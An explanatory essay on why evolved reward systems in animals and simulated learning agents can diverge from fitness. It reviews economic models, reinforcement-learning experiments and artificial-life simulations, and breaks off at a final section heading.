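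In their model, temptation also has a function. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of a particular hunt but poor information about whether he can safely skip a meal, because famine can follow many years of plenty. A very strong liking for meat would send him on reckless hunts. A moderate liking works better if it comes with discomfort at leaving available meat uneaten. In one numerical case, the best design gives a reward of 1/8 for taking an option and −1/4 for refusing it when it is in plain view. The total incentive to take it is then 3/8 when it is in view and 1/8 when it isn't. A dieter's misery in a steakhouse could therefore come from a system that worked well for the dieter's ancestors.

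### Ignorance or importance

If rewards only correct misjudgements, an outcome can be vital and yet need no reward, provided that the animal understands it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, take this idea further with a model that divides information between the genes and the animal. Let G be the inherited guess at the best action, built up over the lineage's history, and L the animal's own guess from local conditions. Their variances, v_G and v_L, measure how unreliable they are. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best action, the best choice is a weighted average:

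x* = λG + (1 − λ)L, where λ = (1/v_G) / (1/v_G + 1/v_L)

The animal knows L but not G. It will still choose x* if it maximises its expected fitness minus a penalty for straying from G:

U = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − G)²

The weight on the penalty simplifies to v_L/v_G, the variance of the animal's local guess divided by the variance of its inherited guess. If the inherited guess is 10 grains of salt a day, the local guess is 15, and the local guess has four times the variance, the weight is 4 and the animal eats 11 grains a day.

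Rayo and Robson illustrate the result with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers pose more danger overall than polar bears, yet hikers worry more about the bears. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so an inherited fear can be enough to guide them. But they have many good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on what they can see.

It is less clear how far ignorance replaces importance, and Rayo and Robson changed their claim between versions of the paper. In the first 2013 version, Rayo and Robson (2013) said the usual view, that preferences reflect contributions to fitness, was incomplete, and held that both significance and ignorance matter. In the 2014 revision, they called the usual view inaccurate and wrote that the preference depends on "the individual's degree of ignorance regarding its significance". The salt example supports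 the milder version. If every mistake about salt reduced fitness by twice as much, the penalty for straying from G would double. So if an animal understands two outcomes equally badly, the more important one should carry the stronger reward.

Korb and Brumley accept that rewards correct animals' errors of prediction. They think the economists conclude from this that rewards bear no relation to fitness, and they object that this would follow only if the errors were random. If animals underrate good actions and overrate bad ones, the corrections will favour the good actions. Korb and Brumley also speculate that feelings drove behaviour before any animal could forecast, and that rewards must have matched fitness at that stage.

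Korb and Brumley tested this by simulating agents on a 41-by-41 grid. Each agent inherited a value of y with small mutations, took A when p′ − q′ + y was above zero, and reproduced into a neighbouring square if the action succeeded. In the first experiment, the predictions stayed fixed and only the reward evolved. They ran each setting 30 times and measured the correlation between the agents' rewards and their numbers of offspring. The gap in the table follows from the formula for y.

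| p | q | p′ | q′ | Gap | Mean correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.0125 ± 0.0063 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.0002 ± 0.0067 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0 | +0.0120 ± 0.0074 |

The first and third correlations are statistically different from zero, which refutes a claim that the correlation must always be zero. But they are tiny, since a correlation of 0.0125 means that differences in reward account for less than 0.02 per cent of the variation in offspring. The third setting also does not illustrate gap-filling well, because the agents underrate both actions by 0.01 and so perceive the difference between them correctly.

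A second experiment raises more doubt about whether selection matches the reward to the gap. When predictions never evolved and rewards evolved from the start, the average y reached 0.88 in agents that underrated A, 0.74 in agents that judged it correctly and 0.72 in agents that overrated it. The formula gives zero for the second group and a negative number for the third. This is probably because, once a reward is big enough to produce the right action, a bigger one doesn't reduce fitness, so selection doesn't stop mutation from increasing it. An oversized reward is harmless until conditions change. A mouse with y = 0.08 would stop eating the infected seeds if it learned to rate them below 0.07, but a mouse with y = 0.8 would keep eating them however low its rating fell.

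### Learners with limited time

The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model forecasts the results of its actions. Most animals also have to learn by trial and error, and a distorted reward can speed up this learning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) looked for what they call the optimal reward, the reward function that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness.

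Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid with barriers, with food in one corner and water in another. These corners change from one simulated life to the next, so each agent must learn them again. Every meal relieves hunger for one step and adds one unit of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and updates its estimates after every step.

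Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each one assigned a number to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Many did better than the best function that rewarded eating alone. The winner had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. That row gives thirst a penalty of 0.04, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Functions that made relief from thirst too rewarding produced agents that drank often and ate too little.

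With unlimited time, an agent using Q-learning would learn that drinking leads to eating. Its life is finite, so the penalty helps by giving it an immediate reason to find water. If thirsty agents could eat, the penalty would do little lasting harm, because they would learn to stay at the food. A meal while thirsty brings a reward of 1.0, and a meal after a drink brings only 0.5.

In one version of a second experiment, boxes contained food only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with that function opened empty boxes for the first 10,000 steps and gained no fitness during that time, but they had already learned to open boxes when the food appeared.

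How much a distortion helps depends on the agent's limits. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) built foraging agents that planned a fixed number of steps ahead in a maze where a worm could be eight steps away. They added a reward for actions that the agent had not tried recently. This reward helped agents that could plan a few steps ahead, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning did. It didn't help agents that couldn't plan at all, or agents that planned eight steps ahead and so could always see the worm.

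In another test, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. Agents rewarded only for eating caught fewer than one worm in 100,000 steps, while agents that moved at random caught about 600. With the best mixture of rewards, which gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, agents caught about 7,450. An agent that kept track of where it had already looked caught about 11,500, so the mixture made up for much of the missing memory, but not all. Sorg and colleagues conclude that designers of artificial agents should often reward means as well as ends.

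The optimal reward can't do worse than a reward for fitness alone, because the fitness reward is always one of the candidates, as Singh and colleagues point out in their later paper. The experiments provide evidence that it can do much better.

### Anticipated and experienced reward

An animal may also benefit from expecting an outcome to feel better than it will. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) starts from a finding by psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman that people expect to be much happier in California, but those who live there are no happier than people elsewhere.

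Robson and Samuelson assume two limits on the brain. Reward is bounded, so they put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and an animal can't reliably tell two nearly equal rewards apart. Under these limits, a reward system works best if reward changes steeply around the outcomes the animal is currently choosing between. When circumstances improve, the steep part has to move up to the better outcomes.

Suppose a mouse makes one choice in summer and another in autumn, each worth 10 units of fitness on average if it chooses well. In summer it expects to feel satisfied (reward 1) if its total for the year exceeds 20, and dissatisfied (reward 0) otherwise. It finds a rich patch and gains 14. A normal autumn would bring the total to 24, so it expects to be satisfied. But the summer's success raises the threshold to 24. If the autumn brings 9, the total is 23, and the mouse is dissatisfied even though it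 has comfortably passed the original threshold. Had the threshold stayed at 20, almost any autumn would have satisfied the mouse, and it would have had little reason to choose well.

A mouse that foresaw the shift would expect an even chance of satisfaction whatever it did in summer, so it would have no reason to look for a rich patch. Mice that do not foresee it therefore leave more descendants. They also err in the other direction, because after a bad summer they expect misery and on average feel better than they expected.

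The result resembles Berridge's separation of "wanting" from liking, but it arises without a drug or an experimenter. It also differs from the case of the infected seeds, because the mouse becomes less happy without losing any fitness.

### When one error costs more than another

A mouse that flees from a harmless rustle loses a minute's feeding, but it may die if it ignores an owl. Let c be the harm from fleeing and C the harm from staying put when an owl is there. Fleeing is the better choice whenever the chance of an owl is above c/C. If C is a hundred times c, the mouse should flee when the chance is just over 1 per cent, even though nearly 99 of every 100 flights at that chance will be unnecessary. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle in *Natural Selection and the Regulation of Defenses* (2005). People put up with false alarms from burnt toast because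 a detector that missed a fire would be much worse.

Frequent false alarms alone don't show that a reward is distorted. An animal with accurate rewards and accurate estimates of the odds would have just as many. The reward is distorted when the alarm is crude, so that a rustle with a 1 per cent chance of being an owl causes as much terror as the owl itself. A crude alarm may still be the best one available to selection.

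Samuelson and Swinkels add that it matters whether the animal can discover its mistake in time. In their example, each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a walker who survives notices nothing. Eating a poisonous mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise makes the eater ill. Eating one mushroom is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but an eater who survives learns to avoid the mushrooms. Someone who crosses the swamp 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of dying and gets no warning. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassuring evidence can therefore be worth having, while a similar fear of mushrooms would mostly waste food.

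The same logic may apply to appetite, since a little surplus fat used to do far less harm than starvation. The risk of starvation has since fallen for many people, and Samuelson and Swinkels give the urge to put on 20 pounds before winter as an example of an urge that people can now sensibly resist.

### Rewards that change how others behave

In all these cases the distortion makes up for some limitation in the animal. But when animals respond to one another, even a perfectly informed animal can benefit from a distorted reward. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player that has it, because it changes how opponents play. Selection for higher payoffs therefore doesn't lead to a population of pure payoff maximisers.

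In one example, two mice dig in the same patch with efforts x₁ and x₂. The first mouse's fitness is x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂), because digging by either mouse leaves less for both. Some mice also enjoy digging for its own sake, which gives them an extra reward of d per unit of effort. Each mouse adjusts its effort to the other's until neither wants to change.

| First mouse's d | Second mouse's d | First mouse's fitness | Second mouse's fitness |
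|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.124 |

A mouse that enjoys digging digs more than it should, its neighbour digs less in response, and the first mouse comes out ahead. The trait spreads until every mouse has d = 0.20. All of them are then 28 per cent worse off than mice with accurate rewards would be among themselves, but a mutant with an accurate reward would do worse still, with a fitness of 0.071. The love of digging therefore isn't maladaptive when its carriers are compared with an available alternative, even though the whole population would gain by losing it.

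The advantage depends on neighbours responding to the distortion. If the second mouse could not see or learn that its rival was a keen digger, it would not give way, and the extra digging would only lower the rival's fitness. Heifetz and colleagues find that distortions can survive even when others detect them imperfectly.

*Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018) applies a similar idea to animals that learn by reinforcement. Pairs of learners play a repeated game in which each can cooperate or defect, and the rewards they get from each outcome evolve. Rewards that make mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tend to be stable. Selfish rewards that lead to constant defection also do well. Rewards for the partner's welfare itself evolve only under special conditions. Populations playing the same game can therefore have quite different inherited rewards.

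### How freely rewards can evolve

In most of these models, the researchers find the best reward and assume that selection can reach it. Rayo and Robson let "Nature" choose any utility function and describe this as a metaphor for a long process of trial and error, which they don't model. Robson and Samuelson's model requires a sufficiently rich supply of mutations. Singh and colleagues searched their reward functions almost exhaustively by computer, which no population can do. Korb and Brumley simulated inheritance and mutation, but with at most three evolving numbers per agent. Batali and Grundy's evolved networks could vary in more ways, and they also developed useful distortions.

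Samuelson and Swinkels make the most modest assumption. In their model, fitness has a single peak as y varies, so small mutations that each make a food slightly more or less attractive can lead a population to the best value. This process is more plausible for a taste receptor than for dopamine signalling, where one mutation would probably shift many rewards at once.

If rewards evolve freely, that explains useful distortions better than harmful ones. The supply of mutations that produced the mouse's liking for seeds would also produce mice without it once the fungus spread, and selection would then remove the liking in only about two dozen generations. A distortion that stays harmful for much longer needs another explanation, such as the lack of a variant without it, harm that affects few of its carriers, or some other benefit.

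Even with ideal mutations, selection would leave small errors in place, because fitness barely changes near the best reward. Suppose a mouse makes one important choice in its life, its perceived differences are spread evenly over a range of 0.4, and its average chance of success is 0.2. If it misjudges every difference by the same amount, a reward 0.02 away from the best value lowers its fitness by about 0.25 per cent. An error a tenth as large lowers fitness by only a hundredth as much, giving a selection coefficient (s) of 0.000025. Drift would outweigh selection against an error that small in a population with an effective size below 20,000.

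## Early simulations of agents that inherit their rewards

In the early 1990s, computer scientists began to simulate populations whose rewards started out random and had to evolve, rather than assuming that selection can reach the best reward. Each agent usually has two neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers through connections of different strengths, called weights. The action network turns what the agent senses into a move. The evaluation network scores how good the agent's situation is, so it serves as the reward function.

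Each agent inherits evaluation weights and action weights, with some mutations. The evaluation weights stay fixed for life. The action weights change with experience, so that moves leading to a high evaluation become more likely. Offspring inherit the weights their parents were born with, without anything their parents learned. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) uses much the same design.

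### Ackley and Littman's world

The best-known early simulation of this kind is in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992). *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the simulated world as a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Agents die if they run out of energy or meet a predator, and can reproduce once they store enough energy. They either copy their own genes, with mutations, or mix them with those of a nearby agent. The programmers set no target score, so fitness depends only on how well an agent survives and reproduces.

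The reward in this world is the change in evaluation from one step to the next. If an agent rated its situation at 0.3 a moment ago and rates it at 0.5 now, it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. An agent whose evaluation network gives high ratings near food will therefore learn to approach food.

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both evolved and learned with populations that did only one of the two, and measured the average time to extinction. Populations that did both lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

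The small gap between the first two results is some evidence against the view that good rewards have to evolve. Learners survived nearly as long without evolution, even though nothing improved their evaluations from one generation to the next. However, extinction time may overstate how well most of the learners did, because a few agents whose evaluations happened to be good could keep a population going.

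### How learned behaviour becomes innate

In the populations that both learned and evolved, Ackley and Littman examined the genes that affected how agents approached food. Early in a run, the evaluation genes were similar across the population, while the genes for the initial action weights varied. Later the pattern reversed. Selection tends to keep genes uniform when variants are harmful, so the reversal suggests that selection had shifted from the evaluation network to the action network. The first agents had to learn to approach food and needed an evaluation network that rated it highly, whereas their descendants approached food from birth.

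Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Learning keeps animals alive until mutations produce the same behaviour without learning. Selection then favours the innate version, because learners make mistakes while they learn.

Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* describes a simple simulation of agents with 20 connections, in which only one of about a million possible on-off patterns is useful. Each gene fixes a connection as on or off, or leaves it open for the agent to guess, and every agent gets 1,000 guesses. A single wrong fixed connection makes success impossible. An agent with ten correct connections and ten open ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance per guess, which gives it about a 62 per cent chance of finding the pattern in its lifetime. With only five open connections, the chance per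 guess is 1 in 32, and the agent will usually find the pattern early. Selection can therefore favour agents that inherit only part of the pattern. In the simulations, evolution found the complete pattern only when agents could learn.

But the programmers told each agent when it had succeeded. Batali and Grundy object that an animal has to get this information from its own motivation system, which also has to evolve.

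### How innate behaviour can shield a bad reward

If agents approach food from birth, a bad evaluation of food harms them less. Ackley and Littman use the term "shielding" for cases where one component prevents selection from acting on another's faults. For food, the late pattern in the genes is consistent with an inherited action network shielding an inherited evaluation network.

Suppose a mutation makes an agent's evaluation network rate food as bad. In a population that has to learn to approach food, carriers of the mutation might leave 10 per cent fewer descendants, and in the one-copy model selection would take 92 generations to reduce the mutation's frequency from 99 to 1 per cent. If agents approach food from birth and carriers leave only 0.5 per cent fewer descendants, the same decline would take 1,840 generations. At that smaller disadvantage, drift would outweigh selection in a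 population with an effective size below 100, so the harmful evaluation could spread to every agent by chance. If the food then changed its appearance, agents would have to learn to approach it again and the harmful evaluation would again be a 10 per cent disadvantage, but there might be no agents left with the better evaluation.

This protection is limited because agents learn throughout life, and a bad evaluation gradually trains even those born with good instincts to avoid food. The harm depends on how much of this learning has happened by the time an agent breeds. A sound evaluation can also partly shield a bad instinct from selection, because the agent can learn to overcome the instinct. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the shift in the food genes or measured its strength.

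*Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes a related way for reward to lose importance. Mutations might let information other than reward influence learning, and selection would keep them if they made learning more efficient. Over many generations, a species would come to depend less on explicit reward. Selection on the reward itself would then probably weaken.

### Batali and Grundy's three worlds

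Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these largely determined which agents died and which reproduced. To make the test harder, Batali and Grundy gave their agents only the number of the current state, written as four binary digits, with no hint about which digits mattered for fitness.

Each of their worlds has 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. An action takes the agent to another state, which adds 1, 0 or −1 to its score. The worlds differ in their rules:

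- In count-flip, each action changes one binary digit. States with two 1s are good, and states with more are bad.
- In mod-inc, each action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state number. A state's value depends on the remainder when its number is divided by three.
- In small-world, multiples of four are good, numbers one above a multiple of four are bad, and the rest are neutral. A short formula determines where each action leads.

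Batali and Grundy tried three kinds of agent, each with and without learning. "Direct" agents use the two-network design described above. "Predictors" estimate the reward for each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. They learn by comparing their estimates with the evaluation network's output. "Modellers" predict the next state and choose the action whose predicted state gets the highest evaluation. They learn from the state that actually follows.

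Every population had 60 agents, and those with higher scores were more likely to reproduce. The table gives the score after 200 generations, averaged over ten runs. In one round of learning, an agent meets every state once.

| Agent | Learning rounds | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Direct | 100 | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Direct | 500 | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
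| Predictor | none | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Predictor | 100 | 0.699 | 0.520 | 0.517 |
| Predictor | 500 | 0.616 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Modeller | none | 0.534 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Modeller | 100 | 0.429 | 0.287 | 0.452 |
| Modeller | 500 | 0.479 | 0.294 | 0.545 |

Predictors that didn't learn did best in count-flip and mod-inc. Learning reliably helped only in small-world, and even there it made no significant difference to predictors. One reason is that the score is an average over the whole life, so early mistakes lower a learner's score even if it ends up behaving as well as an agent with good instincts.

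The worlds also differ in how easily an agent can separate what is good from how to get it. In small-world, states with similar binary numbers tend to have similar fitness, which makes a reward function relatively easy to evolve. Choosing the right action is harder there than in count-flip. It therefore helps if evolution supplies the reward and learning supplies the actions. In the other two worlds, evolving a good reward function is about as hard as evolving good actions in count-flip, and nothing in mod-inc is easy.

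The Baldwin effect also appeared in the small-world simulation. First-generation agents had random rewards, so learning didn't improve their performance, but by generation 20 it did. In a longer run with predictors, agents from generation 400 performed better at birth than agents from generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

### How closely the rewards tracked fitness

Batali and Grundy measured the correlation between the reward an agent's evaluation network gave each state and the state's fitness value. For direct agents with 100 rounds of learning, it reached about 0.25 in count-flip, 0.4 in mod-inc and just over 0.7 in small-world. A correlation of 0.25 means differences in fitness between states account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in reward. The correlations rose early in the runs and then levelled off, and increasing the rounds of learning to 500 didn't raise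 them further.

Batali and Grundy also tested whether their learning agents improved because of learning or because they inherited better instincts. They gave each newborn agent random action or prediction weights, so it inherited a reward function but no useful instincts. Direct agents and predictors both scored lower than before, so instincts had been contributing. But the predictors now evolved rewards that tracked fitness more closely. The experiment wasn't designed to test shielding, but this is good evidence for it, because agents without instincts depended fully on their rewards. Direct agents, however, evolved rewards of about the same accuracy with or without inherited instincts, so something else must have limited that accuracy.

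### A useful error and its cost

Batali and Grundy examined the rewards of one direct agent from generation 200 in small-world. Its learning rule treated an action as right if the reward for the resulting state was above 0.5, and as wrong otherwise. The table shows the agent's options in two of the sixteen states.

| Current state | Action | Next state | Fitness value | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
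| 12 | 0 or 3 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 12 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 11 | 0 or 3 | 14 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 11 | 1 | 12 | +1 | 0.984 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 | −1 | 0.005 |

No action from state 12 leads to a good state. If the agent rewarded only good states, its learning rule would treat all four actions as wrong, whether they led to a neutral state or a harmful one. But the agent overvalues state 14, which is neutral, so the rule treats action 1, which leads there, as right. The agent nearly always chose action 0 before learning, which took it to the harmful state 13, and nearly always chose action 1 afterwards.

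The same error does harm in state 11. Action 1 leads to state 12, which is worth a point, but action 0 leads to the overvalued state 14 and also counts as right. The agent was already inclined to choose action 0 and still does after learning. Overvaluing state 10 leads to a similar mistake in state 7.

If the agent starts once from each state and takes its most likely actions, it earns a total of 1 point before learning and 10 points afterwards. The best possible total is 12, and it loses the other two points in states 7 and 11. The agent therefore learns most of what it needs from its inaccurate reward.

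It is unclear whether selection favoured this distortion because of the benefits that Batali and Grundy emphasise. The agent overvalues states 2, 10 and 14, which are all even, as are all the good states. It rewards nearly every even state and almost no odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0, so the evaluation network could produce most of this pattern from the last digit alone. A reward for even states alone would have a correlation of 0.71 with fitness, the same as this agent's reward. The last digit may have been a convenient proxy for good states, much as sweetness is for calories, and the benefit in state 12 a lucky side effect.

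Settling this would require agents with a more accurate reward to compete against agents with the distorted one. A rough count suggests that the contest would be close. Suppose an agent rewards only good states and chooses at random in states 0, 8 and 12, where it can't reach a good state. It would lose an average of 1.25 points there, but could gain 2 points by choosing correctly in states 7 and 11. The accurate reward might therefore win, although this count leaves out any difference in how quickly the two agents learn.

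### Errors that fit together

In one evolved small-world agent, the prediction network almost always gave 1 as the first binary digit of the next state, so it predicted only states 8 to 15. This did little damage, because states eight apart have the same fitness value in that world, and it halved the number of states the evaluation network had to handle. The evaluation network gave almost no reward to states 0 and 4, which are among the best, but the agent never predicted them, so the error never affected its choices. The inherited prediction bias therefore completely shielded this part of the reward function from selection.

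The modellers' predictions became slightly less accurate over the generations, although their scores rose. Batali and Grundy trace this to the start of the runs, when the evaluation networks were nearly random and accurate predictions did not help. Selection favoured prediction errors that happened to produce good choices when combined with bad evaluations. Evaluation networks then evolved to work with those errors. A mutant that correctly predicted state 4 would not benefit, because its evaluation network gives that state almost no reward. As in Ely's model of accumulated patches, correcting one part alone could make the whole agent worse.

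Batali and Grundy conclude that there was "no adaptive benefit to accurate representations" in their worlds. This goes against their opening argument that selection strongly favours accurate motivation systems. Their results support the weaker claim that selection favours systems which produce good behaviour. An accurate reward can produce good behaviour, but so may good instincts or errors that cancel out.

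A learning signal can also become useful because inherited behaviour has evolved to suit it. Nolfi and Floreano's *Learning and Evolution* describes simulated animals that reproduced according to how much food they found, but learned only to predict what they would sense next. Their lineages came to find more food than lineages that didn't learn. The computer scientist Inman Harvey suspected that learning merely repaired damage from mutations. Nolfi tested this by giving the same prediction task to agents from the non-learning lineages, and learning reduced the amount of food they found. Prediction error is not a reward in the usual sense, but the usefulness of an inherited reward could depend on inherited behaviour in the same way.

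### When an inaccurate signal is worth using

Todd and Miller (1991) studied how the accuracy of an internal reward signal affects its use. Their agents had three-node networks and evolved to detect features of the environment that correlated with fitness. Batali and Grundy report that the relationship between the signal's accuracy and its use was U-shaped, so use did not always increase with accuracy.

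Suppose a mouse judges by smell whether a berry is safe, and can use these judgements to learn which colour to eat. If they are right only half the time, the mouse can't learn anything from them. If they are always right, it can rely on smell and has no need to learn about colour. But if they are right 75 per cent of the time, a mouse that sniffs eleven red berries and goes with the majority will judge red correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Learning about colour is therefore most valuable when smell is moderately accurate, and a graph of its evolution time against the accuracy of smell would probably be U-shaped.

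An inherited reward can be quite unreliable on each occasion and still produce good habits if its errors are random, because learning averages them out. Learning can't correct a consistent error this way. For example, if poisonous red berries always smell safe, a mouse that sniffs them more often will become more confident that they are safe.

### From simulated worlds to animals

These simulations show that selection can build a useful reward function from a random starting point, even if no agent has direct information about its own fitness. They also show that selection can leave a reward function inaccurate for hundreds of generations while behaviour improves. Neither result depends on the details of animal brains.

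The speeds and frequencies in these simulations may not match those in animals. With at most 60 breeding agents, drift outweighs selection against any fault that lowers fitness by less than about 0.8 per cent. Most offspring in Batali and Grundy's populations also had random changes to every inherited weight, which is far more mutation than animals undergo, so some inaccuracy may reflect how often mutation disturbed the networks. The benefit of overvaluing state 14 also depends on a learning rule that divides all outcomes into right and wrong. An animal that could learn from finer differences in reward might not need the distortion.

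Instinct may also shield rewards from selection less in animals than in these simulations. In the simulations, genes specify the strength of every connection, so evolution can make a learned behaviour innate by changing the same connections that learning changes. Nolfi and Floreano doubt that a real genome could specify connections so precisely. They cite work by Giles Mayley showing that learned behaviour becomes innate more readily when small genetic changes and small learned changes have similar effects. Where the effects differ, animals may have to keep learning a behaviour, which would leave their rewards exposed to selection.

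According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), most computational studies of the Baldwin effect have used simple genomes, populations without spatial structure, and environments that change slowly or not at all. Batali and Grundy's worlds never changed, and the agents in them did not compete for food or affect one another. Each generation had exactly 60 agents, regardless of how badly the previous one had done, so a harmful reward could not drive a population to extinction, as it could in later simulations with births and deaths.

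## Simulated populations that kept a reward for eating poison

Batali and Grundy's program scored every agent to decide which ones bred. Embodied evolution, a method that began in robotics, does not use scores, and neither did Ackley and Littman's world. Each agent breeds or dies according to its own circumstances, so the population can grow, shrink or die out.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) used this method to see which rewards evolve in agents that start with almost none. In one simulated world, some of the food was poisonous. After hundreds of generations, most populations there had an inherited reward for eating the poisonous food. Selection seems to have failed to remove a harmful reward, though it is unclear how much harm the reward did.

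### Energy, birth and death

The world is a walled rectangle with about 100 items of food and 130 to 150 round agents. Each agent moves using two motors, and its sensors detect the type and distance of objects in front of it. It eats any food that touches the front of its body, so it can avoid an item only by steering away.

An item of normal food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive costs 0.001 units per step, and pushing at full force costs about 0.002 more. At every step an agent has some chance of dying, which rises steeply when its energy runs low and more slowly as it ages. Its chance of producing a child in that step is

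b(e) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1e))

where e is its energy. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make starving agents breed fastest.) An agent with 20 units has a child about once every 2,800 steps and gives the child 40 per cent of its energy. An agent with no energy left still has more than half that chance of breeding, if it lives long enough to use it.

The reward an agent gets in each step is

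r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|

where n is the number of food items it eats and |a| is the strength of its push. The two numbers w_food and w_act are inherited reward weights, and they stay fixed for life. They start close to zero in the first generation. Worlds with a second kind of food have a third weight, which multiplies the number of those items eaten.

A child inherits its parent's weights with random changes. The program draws these changes from a Cauchy distribution, so half are smaller than 0.02 but a few are very large. A given weight changes by more than 1 in about one birth in 80, and by more than 5 in about one in 400. The program keeps every weight between −10 and 10.

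Children inherit no instincts. Each newborn starts with a neural network with random connections, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it every 1,024 steps to increase reward. Kanagawa and Doya ran each world five times with different random numbers. A run lasted about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

### What evolved with one kind of food

Mutation alone can produce large weights in this simulation. Kanagawa and Doya checked this by applying 100 or 1,000 random changes to the weights without any selection. At first the weights stayed near zero, but later they spread towards the extremes.

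The typical total of many Cauchy changes grows in proportion to their number. After 350 generations, this effect would have moved the weight by more than 7 in half of all lineages, ignoring the limits at −10 and 10. A large weight is therefore no evidence that selection favoured it. A weight that moves in the same direction in every run is better evidence.

In all five baseline runs, nearly all of the last 5,000 agents had a positive food weight, and most of these weights were above 4. By chance alone, all five runs would be positive only once in 32 times. The food weight also became positive in several other worlds.

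| World | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | clearly positive | strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, same food supply | 5,718 | 0.8 | clearly positive | positive or negative, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller, same food supply | 120,668 | 4.5 | slightly positive | no clear trend |
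| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | little change | little change |
| Food that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.96 | clearly positive | mostly negative in all five runs |

The split in the movement weight surprised Kanagawa and Doya, who had expected a negative weight because movement uses energy. When they doubled the energy that movement used, all ten test populations died out, and when they raised it by half, five did. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps newborns, which have no other reward to learn from until they find food. The same reward can later make experienced agents too active. Singh and colleagues found that agents similarly benefited from a reward for opening boxes before the boxes held any food.

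A reward for movement seems to work best where food is scattered everywhere and an agent can find it by wandering. In the last world in the table, food appeared around one corner, then moved to the next corner after the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Agents there lived about as long as in the baseline world, but they evolved rewards that saved energy.

Plentiful food in the smaller world nearly stopped the rewards from evolving. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weaker selection, since agents there could survive without much interest in food. That is plausible, but those populations also had far fewer generations to evolve. A run of 10 million steps covers about 1,600 average lifetimes in the baseline world and only 85 in the smaller one. Over 85 generations, mutation would typically move a weight by less than 2. A fairer comparison would give both worlds the same number of generations.

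### Poison and poor food

The poison world held up to 120 normal food items and 40 poison items, which agents could tell apart at a distance. The paper gives the energy value of poison as −0.4 in one place and −0.6 in another. In most of the five runs, the weight for poison still ended up positive, though smaller than the weight for normal food. The food weight settled at a high value, while the poison weight drifted in different directions in different runs.

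Kanagawa and Doya also tried a poor food that added only 0.2 units of energy. Agents gained a little by eating it, yet many evolved a negative weight for it. The weights again ranged widely, from mostly negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food helps agents concentrate on normal food.

As a rough estimate, agents that ate everything in proportion to its abundance would eat one item of poison for every three of normal food. They would gain 3 units from the food and lose 0.6 to the poison, which is 20 per cent of their intake. If each item of poison removed only 0.4 units, the loss would be 13 per cent. Agents that ignored poor food would give up about 6 per cent of their intake. The actual losses may have been different, because the paper reports the weights but not how much poison the agents ate.

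The population as a whole could survive this loss. Kanagawa and Doya supplied extra normal food to make up for the poison, so with each poison item worth −0.6 units, a full set of items was worth 96 units, compared with 100 in the baseline world. An agent that avoided poison could still have done better than its neighbours.

### Why selection left the poison reward in place

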